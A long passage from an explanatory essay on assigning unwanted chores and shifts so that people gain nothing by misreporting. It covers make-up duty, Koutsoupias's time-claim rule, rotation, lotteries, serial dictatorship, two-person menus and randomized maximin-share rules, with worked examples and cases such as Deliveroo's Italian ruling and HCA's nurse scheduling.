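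The Californian evidence for this explanation is weaker than Chan's. After the change, physicians discharged patients faster near the end of a shift, and the increase was larger just before the cutoff than after it, as the theory predicts. But the difference was only 0.05 patients per hour. The hospital also gave each physician their own beds and two designated nurses when it made the change, which could have helped for other reasons.

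Under the new system, the hospital kept to the fixed order even when one physician had patients waiting and another had an empty bed, which was obviously inefficient. One physician called the change "the hardest thing we have ever done". The system was workable partly because a trauma team took the most serious cases and another unit took the minor ones, so the remaining patients were fairly similar.

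*Make-up duty* applies this idea to availability. Someone who declines a slot takes on extra duty later, so the software doesn't have to check whether their reason was true.

To cancel the gain from an absence, the extra duty should match the duty the person could have expected that week. Suppose five people draw lots every week for one night shift, and Ana says she is unavailable in the first week. She avoids a one-in-five chance of getting the shift. The software can make up for this by doubling her chance to two in five in the second week. Over both weeks she then expects 0.4 shifts, the same as if she had been available throughout. Each colleague has a one-in-four chance in the first week and a 15% chance in the second, which also adds up to 0.4. On average, nobody gains or loses from Ana's absence, whether or not she had a good reason.

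Making Ana work the second week's shift for certain would be far too harsh, since she would do 1 shift instead of an expected 0.4. That would be right only in a team of two, where doubling a one-in-two chance makes it a certainty. If she pulls out *after* the draw has given her the shift, she has avoided a whole shift and should make it up on top of her usual one-in-five chance. She could do this by working the second week's shift and having a doubled chance in the third.

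Make-up duty sacrifices little efficiency and can even lower the total burden. If Ana has a wedding this week, the shift really would burden her more now than next week, and make-up duty lets her move it.

This approach depends on people making up a declined shift with an equivalent one. If Ana can decline Saturday nights and work Tuesdays instead, she can still pass the worst work on to others. A New Year's Eve shift may have no equivalent for another year, and someone who is about to resign will never make up the shifts they owe. The hardest case is a person with a chronic illness or a sick child, who keeps owing shifts for absences they didn't choose. An employer who wants to excuse them from making up those shifts still has to know the reasons for the absences.

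A simpler precaution for ordinary rosters is to collect availability before people know what they would be avoiding. In the emergency department Chan studied, the schedule was fixed many months ahead, physicians could ask for only a few specific shifts off, and they rarely traded. A false excuse is less useful to someone who doesn't yet know which night will be bad. The drawback is that people can't know so far ahead when they will really need to be elsewhere.

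### Holding people to the time they claim

Some claims about workload are about how long a task takes. Ana might say that the data cleaning would take her all day, hoping that the software will give it to someone faster. In *Scheduling without payments*, Koutsoupias asks what an allocation rule can achieve if workers are held to the times they report. A worker who reports eight hours for a two-hour task and is assigned it must spend all eight hours on it, while a worker who understates the time still needs the true amount.

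Take the case of one task and two people. Koutsoupias's rule gives the task to the slower person with a probability equal to the shorter reported time divided by twice the longer one. Otherwise the faster person gets it. If Ana truly needs two hours and Ben needs four, Ben's chance is 2/8, or 25%, and Ana's is 75%. This is what happens if Ben is honest and Ana tries different claims:

| Ana's claim | Her chance of getting the task | Her expected hours if held to the claim | Her expected hours if not |
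|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87.5% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 hours (true) | 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 hours | 62.5% | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 8 hours | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |

Ana expects the least work when she reports her time honestly, as long as she is held to the time she claims. Otherwise, she would do best to exaggerate as much as possible. Koutsoupias points out that no positive result is possible without assuming that people are held to their claims. Ben can't gain by exaggerating either. If he claims eight hours instead of four, his chance of getting the task halves but the time he must spend on it doubles, so he expects one hour of work either way.

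The rule is truthful only in expectation, and even that requires sometimes giving the task to the slower person. In the example, the expected total is 2.5 hours, compared with 2 if Ana always did the task. For *n* people, Koutsoupias's general rule keeps the expected total to at most (*n* + 1)/2 times the lowest possible, and he proves that no truthful rule for one task can guarantee less. The limit holds because the fastest person's expected time is at most the time they truly need, and each other person's is at most half of that. The limit is therefore 1.5 times the lowest possible total for two people and 5 times for nine.

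These are worst cases, which arise when one person is far faster than the others. If Ben needed 200 hours instead of four, he would have only a 0.5% chance of getting the task, but that would still add an hour to the expected total. Real colleagues usually differ less in speed. *On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case* (2022) cites a proof by Zhang that, for one task, the average ratio stays below a constant however large the team is, provided that people's times are independent draws from the same distribution. The loss also shrinks if the designer no longer requires honest reports. In *The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money*, Giannakopoulos, Koutsoupias and Kyropoulou (2018) still assume that people are held to their claims. They give a rule for one task that comes as close as the designer likes to the best total once everyone has settled on the report that is best for them, true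 or not.

An employer might be able to hold a technician to a claim about how long a repair will take by requiring them to stay at the site for that many hours. This wouldn't work for Ana if she could finish the cleaning in two hours and spend the other six reading the news. It also doesn't stop anyone from doing the task badly on purpose. Even where the rule works, it deters lies by threatening to waste people's time, so the employer has to be willing to carry out the threat.

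Chan's physicians were in a similar position, since they could look busy only by keeping a patient. They still kept patients longer, because a short delay was less of a burden than a new patient would have been. Holding people to a false signal is enough to deter gaming only if assignments don't depend too strongly on that signal.

### Documents, random checks and penalties

An employer can also investigate, for example by asking for documents. Documents work well for claims that naturally leave a record, such as a hospital appointment or a court date, but badly for a child who wakes up with a fever. Everyone with a genuine reason has to collect the paperwork, and someone has to read it and keep it private.

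Checking only a random sample of claims takes less work, but it requires heavier penalties. In the coin-toss example, Ana's invented meeting saved her 15 points. If the employer checks half the claims, a penalty of 30 points is enough to cancel the gain on average. If it checks one in five, the penalty has to be 75 points, nearly as much as an extra on-call shift and a round of data cleaning combined. Koutsoupias notes that a very high penalty for lying could also hold people to the times they declare.

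Heavy penalties are dangerous because checks can wrongly penalize honest people. Suppose one in ten people with a genuine reason can't prove it. If one claim in five is checked, an honest absentee has a 2% chance of receiving the 75-point penalty. That averages only 1.5 points per honest absence, but the full penalty falls on the few who are checked and can't prove their reason. People who are often absent for good reasons are more likely to be among them.

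Some systems automatically penalise every absence without investigation. The food delivery company Deliveroo did this in Italy, and three trade unions took it to court. Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza Bologna* (2021), an order dated 31 December 2020, describes the system in detail. Unlike chores, delivery slots were something riders wanted, but riders could still book one and then not turn up.

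Deliveroo gave each rider two scores. One, for reliability, fell when a rider didn't log in within the first 15 minutes of a booked session. The other counted how often a rider was available at peak times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Every Monday, the 15% of riders with the best scores could book the following week's sessions from 11 a.m. The next 25% had to wait until 3 p.m., and everyone else until 5 p.m. One rider testified that the first group could book as many as 40 hours a week, the second about 13 to 17, and the last one or two.

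This was easy to run and probably a strong deterrent, but it treated a rider who didn't bother to turn up the same as one who was ill, on strike or looking after a sick child. Deliveroo argued that such riders could log in and then refuse every order. The court pointed out that the app checked their location, so they would have had to travel to the delivery zone first. Cancelling late could also hurt a rider's scores. Deliveroo denied this, but its own website contradicted the denial, and it never explained to the court how it calculated the scores.

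The court found *indirect discrimination*, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The finding concerned riders who took part in strikes, but the court applied the same reasoning to illness, disability and childcare. It ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000. On 2 November 2020, before the ruling, Deliveroo had stopped using the scores to decide booking times.

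The Tribunale di Bologna objected that riders with a proven and legally recognised reason for not cancelling in good time had no way to present it. It did not object to rewarding riders who did cancel in good time. An automatic penalty for absence therefore needs a way to make exceptions, which brings back the documents that the penalty was meant to avoid. Make-up duty also needs exceptions if it leaves a disabled worker owing work that colleagues don't owe.

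Deliveroo could have made an exception for riders with a sick note, using a program it already had. If a rider had an accident that affected consecutive shifts, or if the platform crashed, staff used the program to simulate the missed session and restore the rider's scores.

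## Assigning by rotation or lottery

Once the software knows who is available, the simplest way to stop people from exaggerating how much they dislike a chore is not to ask them. At least three rules can assign chores without information about preferences.

*Rotation* puts everyone in a random order, gives each new task to the next person in line, and then repeats the order. *Weighted rotation* gives each new task to whoever has been assigned the least work so far, as measured by weights the employer sets, and breaks ties at random. An *independent lottery* draws a name for each task, with equal chances regardless of earlier draws.

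Rotation is already common. Highsmith quotes a recent survey of 150 foster care caseworkers and 65 supervisors, whose principles for assigning cases included taking turns and evening out the complexity of cases. Highsmith also notes that HubSpot's customer service software can automatically assign support tickets by rotation.

### How evenly each rule spreads the work

Suppose five people share one night shift a week for a year. Under rotation, two do 11 shifts and three do 10. Under an independent lottery, everyone expects 10.4 shifts, but the unluckiest person typically does seven or eight more than the luckiest. After four years, everyone's share is closer to a fifth, but the typical gap has grown to about 15 shifts.

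Rotation evens out the number of tasks, which is not the same as the workload. Take Ana and Ben's three chores again, with the employer's weights of eight hours for the on-call shift, five for the data cleaning and three for the minutes, and suppose they come up in that order:

| Rule | What it guarantees | Hours for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Nobody is ever more than one task ahead of anyone else | 11 and 5 |
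| Weighted rotation | Nobody's workload is ever ahead of anyone else's by more than the heaviest task | 8 and 8 |
| Independent lottery | Equal workloads on average only | Anything from 8 and 8 to 16 and 0 |

Under weighted rotation, one person takes the eight-hour shift and the other takes the five hours of cleaning. The person with the cleaning has less work, so they also get the minutes, which brings both to eight hours. The split is less even if the minutes come up first and the shift last, because whoever wrote the minutes also gets the shift and ends up with 11 hours against five. The guarantee still holds, because a new task always goes to the person with the least work and so can put them ahead of anyone else by no more than its own weight.

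The lottery has a one-in-four chance of giving all three chores to the same person.

Plain rotation can also line up with the calendar. If seven people take turns being on call for a day each, the same person gets every Saturday. Highsmith shows that rotation evens out workloads in the long run if the mix of incoming tasks stays the same over time, but here the mix changes on Saturdays. Drawing a new order for each round fixes the problem, although someone will occasionally be on call two days in a row. Weighted rotation also works if Saturdays get a higher weight.

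### What people can still misreport

All three rules are strategyproof about stated costs because they don't use stated costs to assign tasks. This protection holds after the draw as well as before it, since an unlucky Ana could not have done better by describing her preferences differently.

A team member can still lie about her availability. A fake meeting is easier to time under rotation than under a lottery, because she knows when her turn is coming. If the software skips her turn when she is absent, every well-timed meeting saves her a task. The software should instead keep her at the front of the line until she has taken one. She can then gain only by avoiding a bad task and getting a less unpleasant one.

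Weighted rotation does this automatically, because someone who skips a task still has the lowest total and is next in line for another. But it also overloads people who have been away for good reasons. A nurse who comes back from three months of parental leave would have by far the lowest total and would get every task until she caught up. The software should credit her with the team's average workload for the time she was away.

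Staff can also manipulate the weights given to tasks if they log their own hours. Suppose Ben has done the shift and Ana has done the cleaning, which took less time, so the minutes should go to Ana. If Ana logs nine hours for the cleaning instead of five, the minutes go to Ben. An employer can prevent this by fixing a weight for each type of task in advance, but those weights will be wrong for some tasks, such as a case that looks simple and takes months.

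The software should also count all the work it has assigned to each person, including work already finished. Some agencies in the foster care survey give the next case to whoever has the fewest open cases. Highsmith points out that caseworkers who close cases faster could then get more of them. The same incentive to work slowly led emergency physicians to keep patients too long. A running total of assigned cases doesn't depend on how fast someone closes them. The drawback is that someone stuck on a difficult case keeps getting new ones.

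Finally, people can hide their skills. If only Spanish speakers can take certain cases, a caseworker who keeps quiet about her Spanish never gets them. Survey respondents said that matching cases to competence left seasoned caseworkers "overwhelmed" by one difficult case after another, which gives them a good reason to look less competent. Weighted rotation weakens this incentive because difficult cases count towards a person's total and spare them other work.

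### What it costs not to ask

A fair lottery gives Ana and Ben an expected total burden of 100, as does rotation or weighted rotation with a random starting order. Giving each chore to whoever reported the lower burden led to a total of 90 when both were honest and 95 after Ana's carefully chosen lie.

So using the lottery to prevent the lie adds ten points to the total, while the lie itself adds five. Ana and Ben's manager would do better to tolerate the lie if the total were all that mattered.

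The lottery does worse than Ana's lie because it gives each chore to the wrong person half the time, while her lie misdirects only the cleaning. Giving a chore to the wrong person adds ten points for the shift, five for the cleaning and five for the minutes, or 20 in total. With two people, the lottery adds half of this sum on average, which is ten points. It therefore beats a rule that people lie to only when the misdirected chores account for more than half of the sum. This happened when Ben lied back, because the shift and the cleaning both went to the wrong person, which added 15 points, five more than the lottery's average.

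A single liar usually does less damage in a bigger team, and the result can still be better than a lottery. Suppose a shift would be a burden of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 for five people. If the first person lies, the shift goes to the second, whose burden is 20, while a lottery would impose an average burden of 30. If all five report the highest number the form accepts, the software has to break the tie at random, which amounts to a lottery.

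But the total hides who pays:

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, lowest total | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Ana lies | 20 | 75 | 95 |
| Fair lottery (expected) | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ana expects the same burden from the lottery as from honest reports, so only Ben is worse off under the lottery, by ten points. He would still much prefer that to being lied to, which would leave him 35 points worse off. A manager who worries more about the worst-off person than about the total burden has a good reason to choose a rule that doesn't rely on reports.

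The team should probably use weighted rotation, because a lottery has a one-in-eight chance of giving Ben all three chores, a burden of 100. When the chores come up in the order above, weighted rotation gives Ana a burden of 50 whichever bundle she gets, and gives Ben either 40 or 60. Neither ever exceeds their maximin share. This is partly luck, because the employer's hours happen to track what the two of them dislike.

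### Trades that rotation leaves undone

The ten-point loss comes from one example. Highsmith's Proposition 1 shows more generally that the longer a rotation runs, the less likely its assignment is to be Pareto efficient, with the probability approaching zero.

Rotation eventually gives everyone some of every kind of task. If two people disagree about how much worse one kind is than another, the person who sees less difference can take one of the worse tasks from the other in exchange for several milder ones, and both come out ahead.

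Ana minds a shift 2.5 times as much as a round of minutes (50 points against 20), while Ben minds a shift 1.6 times as much (40 against 25). After a few weeks of rotation, both have done some shifts and some minutes. If Ana had given Ben one of her shifts and taken two of his rounds of minutes, each would have saved 50 points and taken on 40, leaving both ten points better off.

That trade leaves Ana with one more task than before and Ben with one fewer, but in this case both could also gain while keeping the same number of tasks. Ana could give Ben a shift and a round of minutes in exchange for two rounds of cleaning. She would save 70 and take on 60, and he would save 70 and take on 65. Rotation misses both trades because nobody told the software about the preferences that make them worthwhile.

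The trading argument applies equally to burdens and to the positively valued tasks in Highsmith's model. But the proposition doesn't measure how much is lost. If Ana minded a shift 2.01 times as much as the minutes and Ben exactly twice as much, the rotation would still almost surely be inefficient, but they would gain almost nothing by trading. The argument also assumes that burdens are additive. Someone who finds a second round of data cleaning much worse than the first may not want the two-for-two trade.

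Rotation loses little by ignoring preferences when colleagues agree about what is unpleasant. If everyone dreads New Year's Eve about equally compared with an ordinary night, asking who dreads it most would barely improve the assignments. Rotation loses a lot when preferences differ, as foster care caseworkers' do over children's ages, languages and home addresses.

Highsmith also proves that no rule can be both Pareto efficient and balanced for every sequence of tasks that might arrive. The software has to assign each task immediately, and if workloads must be even at the end, giving Ana a task today may prevent it from giving her a more suitable one tomorrow. Highsmith's method balances workloads only in the long run, and it is not strategyproof.

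### When staff feel their preferences don't count

Points also don't account for resentment. Highsmith cites evidence that poorly matched cases contribute to high turnover among caseworkers and worse outcomes for foster children. Some survey respondents thought putting equal caseloads ahead of caseworkers' preferences could affect the quality of their work.

The loudest recent complaints come from nurses at HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital chain, who say that schedules made by a program called Timpani don't follow the preferences they state. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) describes a program that takes in staff preferences, competencies and scheduling rules and runs millions of scenarios to find the best schedule for a unit. Timpani therefore does not assign shifts by rotation.

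*HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports allegations from several sites about ignored shift preferences and staffing. According to El Financiero's *IA 'esclaviza' a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), nurses who contributed to a report on AI in hospitals say that Timpani made them work six shifts in a row. That report, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), opens with a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She works a night she had asked to have off, after a week of failing to find anyone who could override the scheduling system. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that HCA nurses planned a protest in Tampa for 2 December to call on the company to end its contracts with Palantir, the data company that helped build the scheduling system. The nurses claimed that the system's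 real purpose was to cut staff. HCA's stated purpose, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*, was to ease staff shortages and keep nurses from leaving.

HCA Healthcare's April 2025 account, which predates these complaints, reports that nurses got 98% of the days off they requested. It also describes a nursing director who promised to review the schedules herself. The 98% and the complaints can both be accurate. About 7,000 people used Timpani daily at the time, so if each asked for one day off a month, 2% would mean 140 refusals a month. The program has since spread to more than 130 hospitals. The 98% figure also covers only days off, so it has no bearing on six shifts in a row, and HCA gives no figure from before Timpani for comparison.

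A rotation would at least avoid asking nurses what they want and then appearing to ignore the answer. We can only guess whether they would resent it less.

At Amazon, managers objected to staffing levels, not to the treatment of anyone's preferences. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) summarises a Business Insider report that warehouse managers repeatedly overrode an AI system's staffing recommendations and found "loopholes" to add staff hours. They reportedly thought the system failed to identify which areas urgently needed people, and the constant overrides seemed to keep it from working properly. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) summarises an earlier Business Insider story about a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move to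 busier spots. Internal documents projected that it could save nearly 7 million hours of labour a year. Amazon calls the projected savings inaccurate, attributes them to hypothetical models and says managers stay in charge.

Rotations have overrides, as does Amazon's system, which isn't a rotation. Highsmith notes that foster care supervisors already sometimes depart from balanced assignments to suit caseworkers' preferences. If a supervisor can skip Ana's turn, she can lobby the supervisor, so the rule is no longer strategyproof in practice, even though the software still doesn't collect her preferences. The system should therefore record each override and keep Ana at the front of the line when she is skipped.

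Nordqvist (2026), in *Workers with worse shifts than their colleagues were more likely to leave*, describes a Harvard Business School working paper by Paige Tsai, Ryan Buell and Chiara Farronato. The researchers analysed about 167,000 shifts worked by 1,189 employees at nine restaurants between late 2021 and November 2023. They had workers rate schedules, then estimated how likely people with poor schedules were to leave within two weeks. The estimate was 5.10% when colleagues had better schedules and 2.61% when colleagues' schedules were also poor. If those rates held for a whole year, about 74% of the first group would leave, compared with about 50% of the second.

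This is an association, and the restaurants didn't assign schedules at random. Better schedules tended to go to employees who sold more per guest and were less likely to leave anyway. In a separate controlled experiment, being worse off than others made people see a schedule as less fair and lowered their intention to stay. This supports a causal reading, though the experiment didn't measure actual resignations.

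Tsai, Buell and Farronato compared workers' schedules with their colleagues' schedules, and did not test whether anyone had listened to the workers' preferences. Their results therefore favour evenness, which rotation is good at providing. Restaurants that spread good schedules more evenly had lower turnover, with no detectable effect on sales or tips. But workers also rated schedules with consistent workdays more highly, and a strict rotation of shifts can change everyone's workdays. Rotation could make schedules more equal by making them all worse, and in the same restaurants, higher average schedule quality went with higher sales and tips.

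## Using preferences while keeping honesty the best choice

Rotations and lotteries assign tasks without collecting preferences, so nobody can gain by lying about them. A rule can also use people's stated preferences without giving anyone a reason to lie, usually by letting each person choose from options that their own answers can't change.

### Choosing in order

In a *serial dictatorship*, people choose one after another from whatever is left. The rule could let each person take as many goods as they liked, but everyone would take no chores, so for chores it has to set a quota for each place in the order. *Approximate and Strategyproof Maximin Share Allocation of Chores with Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Li and Wu, 2020) studies a version in which each person takes their whole quota in a single turn.

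This rule is strategyproof as long as the order and the quotas don't depend on anyone's reports. When Ana's turn comes, nothing she says can change which chores are left, so she does best to take the ones she minds least. She doesn't need to know anything about Ben, and watching his choices each week doesn't help her.

If people take turns picking one chore at a time, honesty may not be the best choice. Suppose Ana and Ben divide emails, filing, stocktaking and phones this way, with Ana picking first. Ana minds emails least, then filing, stocktaking and phones. Ben minds phones least, then filing, emails and stocktaking. If both choose honestly, Ana takes emails, Ben takes phones and Ana takes filing, which leaves Ben with stocktaking, the chore he minds most. But if Ben knows that Ana will avoid phones until the end, he can take filing first. Ana then takes stocktaking, and Ben still gets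 phones. People can also gain this way when they take turns choosing things they want, as Harvard Business School students do with courses.

One-at-a-time turns cannot be gamed if the employer already knows how everyone ranks the chores and only the strength of their dislikes is private. The rule uses only the rankings, so lying about how much you dislike a chore doesn't change what you are assigned. *Strategyproof and Approximately Maxmin Fair Share Allocation of Chores* (Aziz, Li and Wu, 2019) proves that in this case nobody does worse than twice their MMS. This approach might suit a ward where everyone clearly prefers days to evenings and evenings to nights.

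When rankings are private, the quotas do most of the work. This is how Ana and Ben's original three chores turn out:

| Who chooses first | First person's quota | Ana's cost | Ben's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | one chore | 20 | 75 | 95 |
| Ben | one chore | 80 | 25 | 105 |
| Ana | two chores | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Ben | two chores | 50 | 60 | 110 |

If the first person takes two chores, neither person ever exceeds their MMS. But with either quota, a random order gives an average total of 100, the same as a lottery that ignores preferences. This rule uses only rankings, and Ana and Ben both dislike the shift most and the minutes least, so it can't take into account that Ana minds the shift more than Ben does.

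Asking for preferences helps when Ana's and Ben's rankings differ. Suppose Ben's burden is instead 30 for the shift, 45 for the cleaning and 25 for the minutes. With a quota of two tasks for the first person, the total burden is 80 if Ana goes first and 85 if Ben does. The average is 82.5, compared with 100 for a lottery.

In a bigger team, equal quotas are hard on whoever chooses last. Suppose five people share 20 chores, four each, and the last person equally hates the four that are left but doesn't mind any of the others. Their MMS is one hated chore, and they have to do four. Quotas of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, from first to last, would limit everyone to three times their MMS. The early choosers do more chores, but they leave behind chores they consider at least as bad as the ones they take. Aziz and colleagues show that with well-chosen quotas, the worst multiple grows only with the logarithm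 of the number of chores per person, and that no quotas can improve on that rate. The drawback is that the chores are split less evenly, with some people doing five and others three.

### Seniority bidding

Many North American airlines build monthly schedules in a similar way. Pilots and cabin crew submit bids, and the software fills their schedules in order of seniority, most senior first. Everyone has to fly roughly a set number of hours, which acts as the quota.

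The software must also ensure that the remaining crew can cover the remaining trips, so it may refuse a senior pilot's request for Christmas off. This check gives the pilot no reason to lie as long as it depends on other people's qualifications and leave, not on the pilot's own bid. A bigger practical difficulty is that a bidding form may not let people describe what they want. A pilot who would accept either of two trips but not both may have to guess which entries will produce the best schedule, even if the rule is strategyproof in theory.

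If seniority sets the picking order, the newest recruits get whatever nobody else wanted, possibly for years, in return for the prospect of moving up. A support desk where most people leave after two years can't offer that prospect, so it would do better to draw a new order at random each month.

### Efficiency and the return of the dictator

The economists Szilvia Pápai, Lars Ehlers and Bettina Klaus found that, for goods, it is very hard for a rule to be strategyproof and Pareto efficient without putting anyone first. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017) sum up this line of work in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*: among rules that don't use chance, only some types of dictatorship meet both requirements. Pápai also arrived at dictatorships without assuming efficiency. She required instead that nobody can change a colleague's bundle without changing their own, and she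 allowed people to have any preferences over bundles. Most of the chore theorems assume additive costs, a much more restrictive condition that leaves room for more rules.

Even dictatorship has a problem with chores. Without quotas, the first person would leave everything to the last, which is efficient but unfair. Sun and Chen (2024) prove in *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency* that no rule of this kind with quotas is always Pareto efficient for chores. For example, if Ben has to take two chores that he minds and Ana doesn't, giving them to her would help him without making her worse off. The result in the original example also isn't Pareto efficient when Ben chooses two chores first.

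Sun and Chen also prove that without chance, no rule can be strategyproof, Pareto efficient and even in burdens. Their standard of evenness is that Ana's burden, after removing one of her chores, is no greater than Ben's, and vice versa. The proof needs only two people and four chores, each of which a person either minds (a cost of 1) or doesn't (0):

1. If both say they mind everything, evenness requires two chores each. Say Ana gets chores A and B.
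2. Now suppose Ana really minds only C and D, while Ben minds all four. Efficiency requires Ana to do A and B, since they cost her nothing. Evenness then requires Ana and Ben to do one each of C and D, so Ana's burden is 1.
3. If Ana claims to mind everything, she is back in the first case, with only A and B. Her burden is 0.

So Ana gains by hiding that she doesn't mind two of the chores. The argument depends on comparing burdens between people. If the team required only EF1, the rule could assign Ben both C and D in the second step, because he wouldn't envy Ana, whose two chores he minds just as much. Ana's lie would then gain her nothing.

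A random order doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sun and Chen cite Zhou's 1990 theorem that when three or more people are each assigned one item, no rule can be strategyproof and Pareto efficient while giving the same expected result to people who report the same preferences.

### Two people and no chance

For two people, researchers know exactly which rules are strategyproof without using chance or payments. Amanatidis and colleagues identified these rules for goods, and Li and colleagues extended the result to chores by swapping the two bundles.

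The swap keeps people honest because Ana's burden from the chores she does equals her total burden for all the chores minus her burden for the ones she avoids. If no lie can increase the value of what she would win in a contest for goods, no lie can reduce the burden of the chores she is left with after the swap. The swap also preserves EF1, because the item whose removal would end Ana's envy moves from the other person's bundle to her own.

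If a rule for goods guarantees each person a fraction α of their MMS, the swapped rule for chores guarantees a burden of at most 2 − α times their MMS. For example, a guarantee of at least half the MMS for goods becomes a guarantee of at most 1.5 times the MMS for chores.

Amanatidis and colleagues prove that every strategyproof rule for two people consists of menus, from which each person picks, and trades that happen only if both people want them. For example, the software could divide four chores by putting two on Ana's list and two on Ben's. Each person crosses one chore off their own list, then does the other one and the chore their colleague crossed off. Each does best by crossing off the chore they mind more. The result is also EF1, because without the chore Ben passed to her, Ana would have only the chore she minds less from her list, while Ben has the one she minds more, so she wouldn't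 envy him.

Li and colleagues show that no strategyproof rule is always EF1 with five or more chores, because an EF1 rule cannot let anyone be sure of avoiding two particular chores. If Ana could be sure of that, Ben might mind only those two chores, and mind them equally. He would have to do both, and removing one wouldn't end his envy. So each person can cross off only one chore, and the longer list must have at least three.

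Suppose Ana has three chores, each a burden of 1 to her, and Ben has two, which would be burdens of 1 and 0 to her. Her total burden is 3, while Ben's chores would give her a burden of only 1, so she would still envy him after removing one of her own. Any other way of dividing up the choices leaves one person with four chores and the other with one, which is even worse if the chores are all alike.

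The best possible MMS ratio for *m* chores is 2 − 1/⌊*m*/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. It is 1 for three chores, 1.5 for four and 1.8 for ten. With two people, the burden of doing every chore is at most twice a person's MMS, so a guarantee of 1.8 is weak.

Two rules with the same guarantee can still treat people very differently. Suppose there are ten chores. Under one rule, Ana crosses off one for Ben to do and does the other nine. Under another, each person gets a list of five, crosses off one, and does the other four plus the one their colleague crossed off. Both rules limit everyone to 1.8 times their MMS. But if the ten chores are identical, the first rule gives Ana nine and the second gives her five, so a designer should consider more than the worst-case figure.

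### The total can be far from the best

A low total burden is harder to guarantee than fairness. Suppose two people can split chores into fractions. One chore would be a burden of 99 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and another would be 1 for Ana and 99 for Ben. The lowest possible total is 2. Splitting both chores equally gives no one a reason to lie, but the total is 100, which is 50 times as much. More extreme burdens can make this ratio arbitrarily large. If the numbers were instead the values of goods, an equal split would be worth 100 out of a possible 198, and an equal split of goods between two people is always worth at least half of the best total.

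Li and colleagues prove that no other strategyproof rule for two people can fix this for divisible chores. For any multiple of the best total that the designer accepts, some set of burdens will push the total above it. Their proof uses a series of examples, each with half as many burdensome chores as the one before. To stay within that multiple, the rule would have to give people a smaller and smaller share of the chores they dislike, and after enough steps the share would have to be negative.

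The theorem covers only rules whose shares change smoothly as reports change, so it leaves out menus that jump from one option to another. It also describes a worst case. For Ana and Ben's original chores, an equal split totals only ten points more than the best total.

### Coordinating the lottery

The 1.8 limit for ten chores applies to rules without chance. If a team accepts honesty on average, it can do much better.

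To soften the bad luck of an independent lottery, Aziz and colleagues let people send back the chores they most dislike, once, for the software to share out again. Their rule is truthful in expectation, but its fairness guarantee is an average over all the draws. Lin and colleagues instead start by fixing each person's chance of getting each chore, then coordinate the draws so that no single result is too unfair. Their simplest rule works like this:

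1. Everyone ranks the chores from worst to mildest. The software adds imaginary chores that cost nothing until the number of chores is a multiple of the number of people, *n*.
2. It cuts each person's ranking into blocks of *n* chores.
3. It finds *n* complete assignments in which everyone does exactly one chore from each of their own blocks, and in which each person gets each chore exactly once across the *n* assignments. A standard theorem about matchings shows that this is always possible.
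4. It picks one of the *n* assignments at random.

As with the earlier coin toss between two piles, lying can't change Ana's expected burden, because her chance of getting any given chore is always one in *n*. But ranking honestly protects her from a bad draw, because she can get only one chore from her worst block.

With Ana and Ben, the software adds one imaginary chore. For both of them, the first block is the shift and the cleaning, and the second is the minutes and the imaginary chore. The software can toss a coin to decide who gets the shift and the minutes and who gets the cleaning. Ana's worst case is then 70, or 1.4 times her MMS, which is within the 1.5 times that the rule guarantees for two people.

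The software could instead have matched the shift against the cleaning and the minutes together, and neither person would then exceed their MMS. Each person would still have a one-half chance of getting each task, so a designer can have the software look for the fairer pairing without letting anyone gain, on average, by lying.

In general, the rule guarantees that each person's total burden is at most 2 − 1/*n* times their MMS. Ana's worst chore can't be a greater burden than her MMS. Each chore she gets from a later block is no worse than the average chore in the block before it, so her later chores together are no greater a burden than an equal share of everything except her worst chore. That share is also below her MMS, so her total burden is below twice her MMS.

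Chores are easier to allocate from rankings than goods are. In *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, Ma, Tao and Wang (2026) give a rule for goods that guarantees everyone a sixth of their MMS in every draw, but they note that no rule using only rankings can guarantee a fixed fraction for groups of every size. For chores, rankings are enough to keep everyone below twice their MMS, and people can usually rank tasks more easily than they can put numbers on them.

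### Nominating the worst chores

The block rule can still give someone their worst chore on top of a nearly full share of the rest. Lin and colleagues avoid this by having each person nominate their *k* worst chores. The software randomly picks *n* − *k* people, who do most of the work but none of the chores they nominated. Each of the other *k* people does one leftover chore, which might be one they nominated.

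This is how nominating a chore affects a person's chance of getting it in a team of five:

| Colleagues who also nominate it | Chance if you nominate it | Chance if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 15% | 35% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |

Nominating a chore always lowers a person's chance of being assigned it by 20 percentage points, whatever the others do. Since everyone has the same number of nominations, each person does best by nominating the chores they mind most.

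Lin and colleagues use a separate version for two people, in which each person nominates one chore. If Ana and Ben nominate different chores, each does the other's nominated chore, and the software splits the rest into two piles and assigns them by coin toss. If they nominate the same chore, the software divides all the chores into two suitable piles and assigns those by coin toss. Ana's expected burden is half her burden from all the chores, plus half her burden from Ben's nominated chore, minus half her burden from the chore she nominated.

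Ana and Ben would both nominate the shift. One pile would then be the shift and the other pile the remaining two chores, so Ana's burden would always be 50 and Ben's would be 40 or 60. If Ana nominated the cleaning instead, she would have to do the shift, and her expected burden would rise to 60. With only three chores, the rule amounts to tossing a coin for who chooses two chores first, so it has the same average total of 82.5 if Ben minds the cleaning most.

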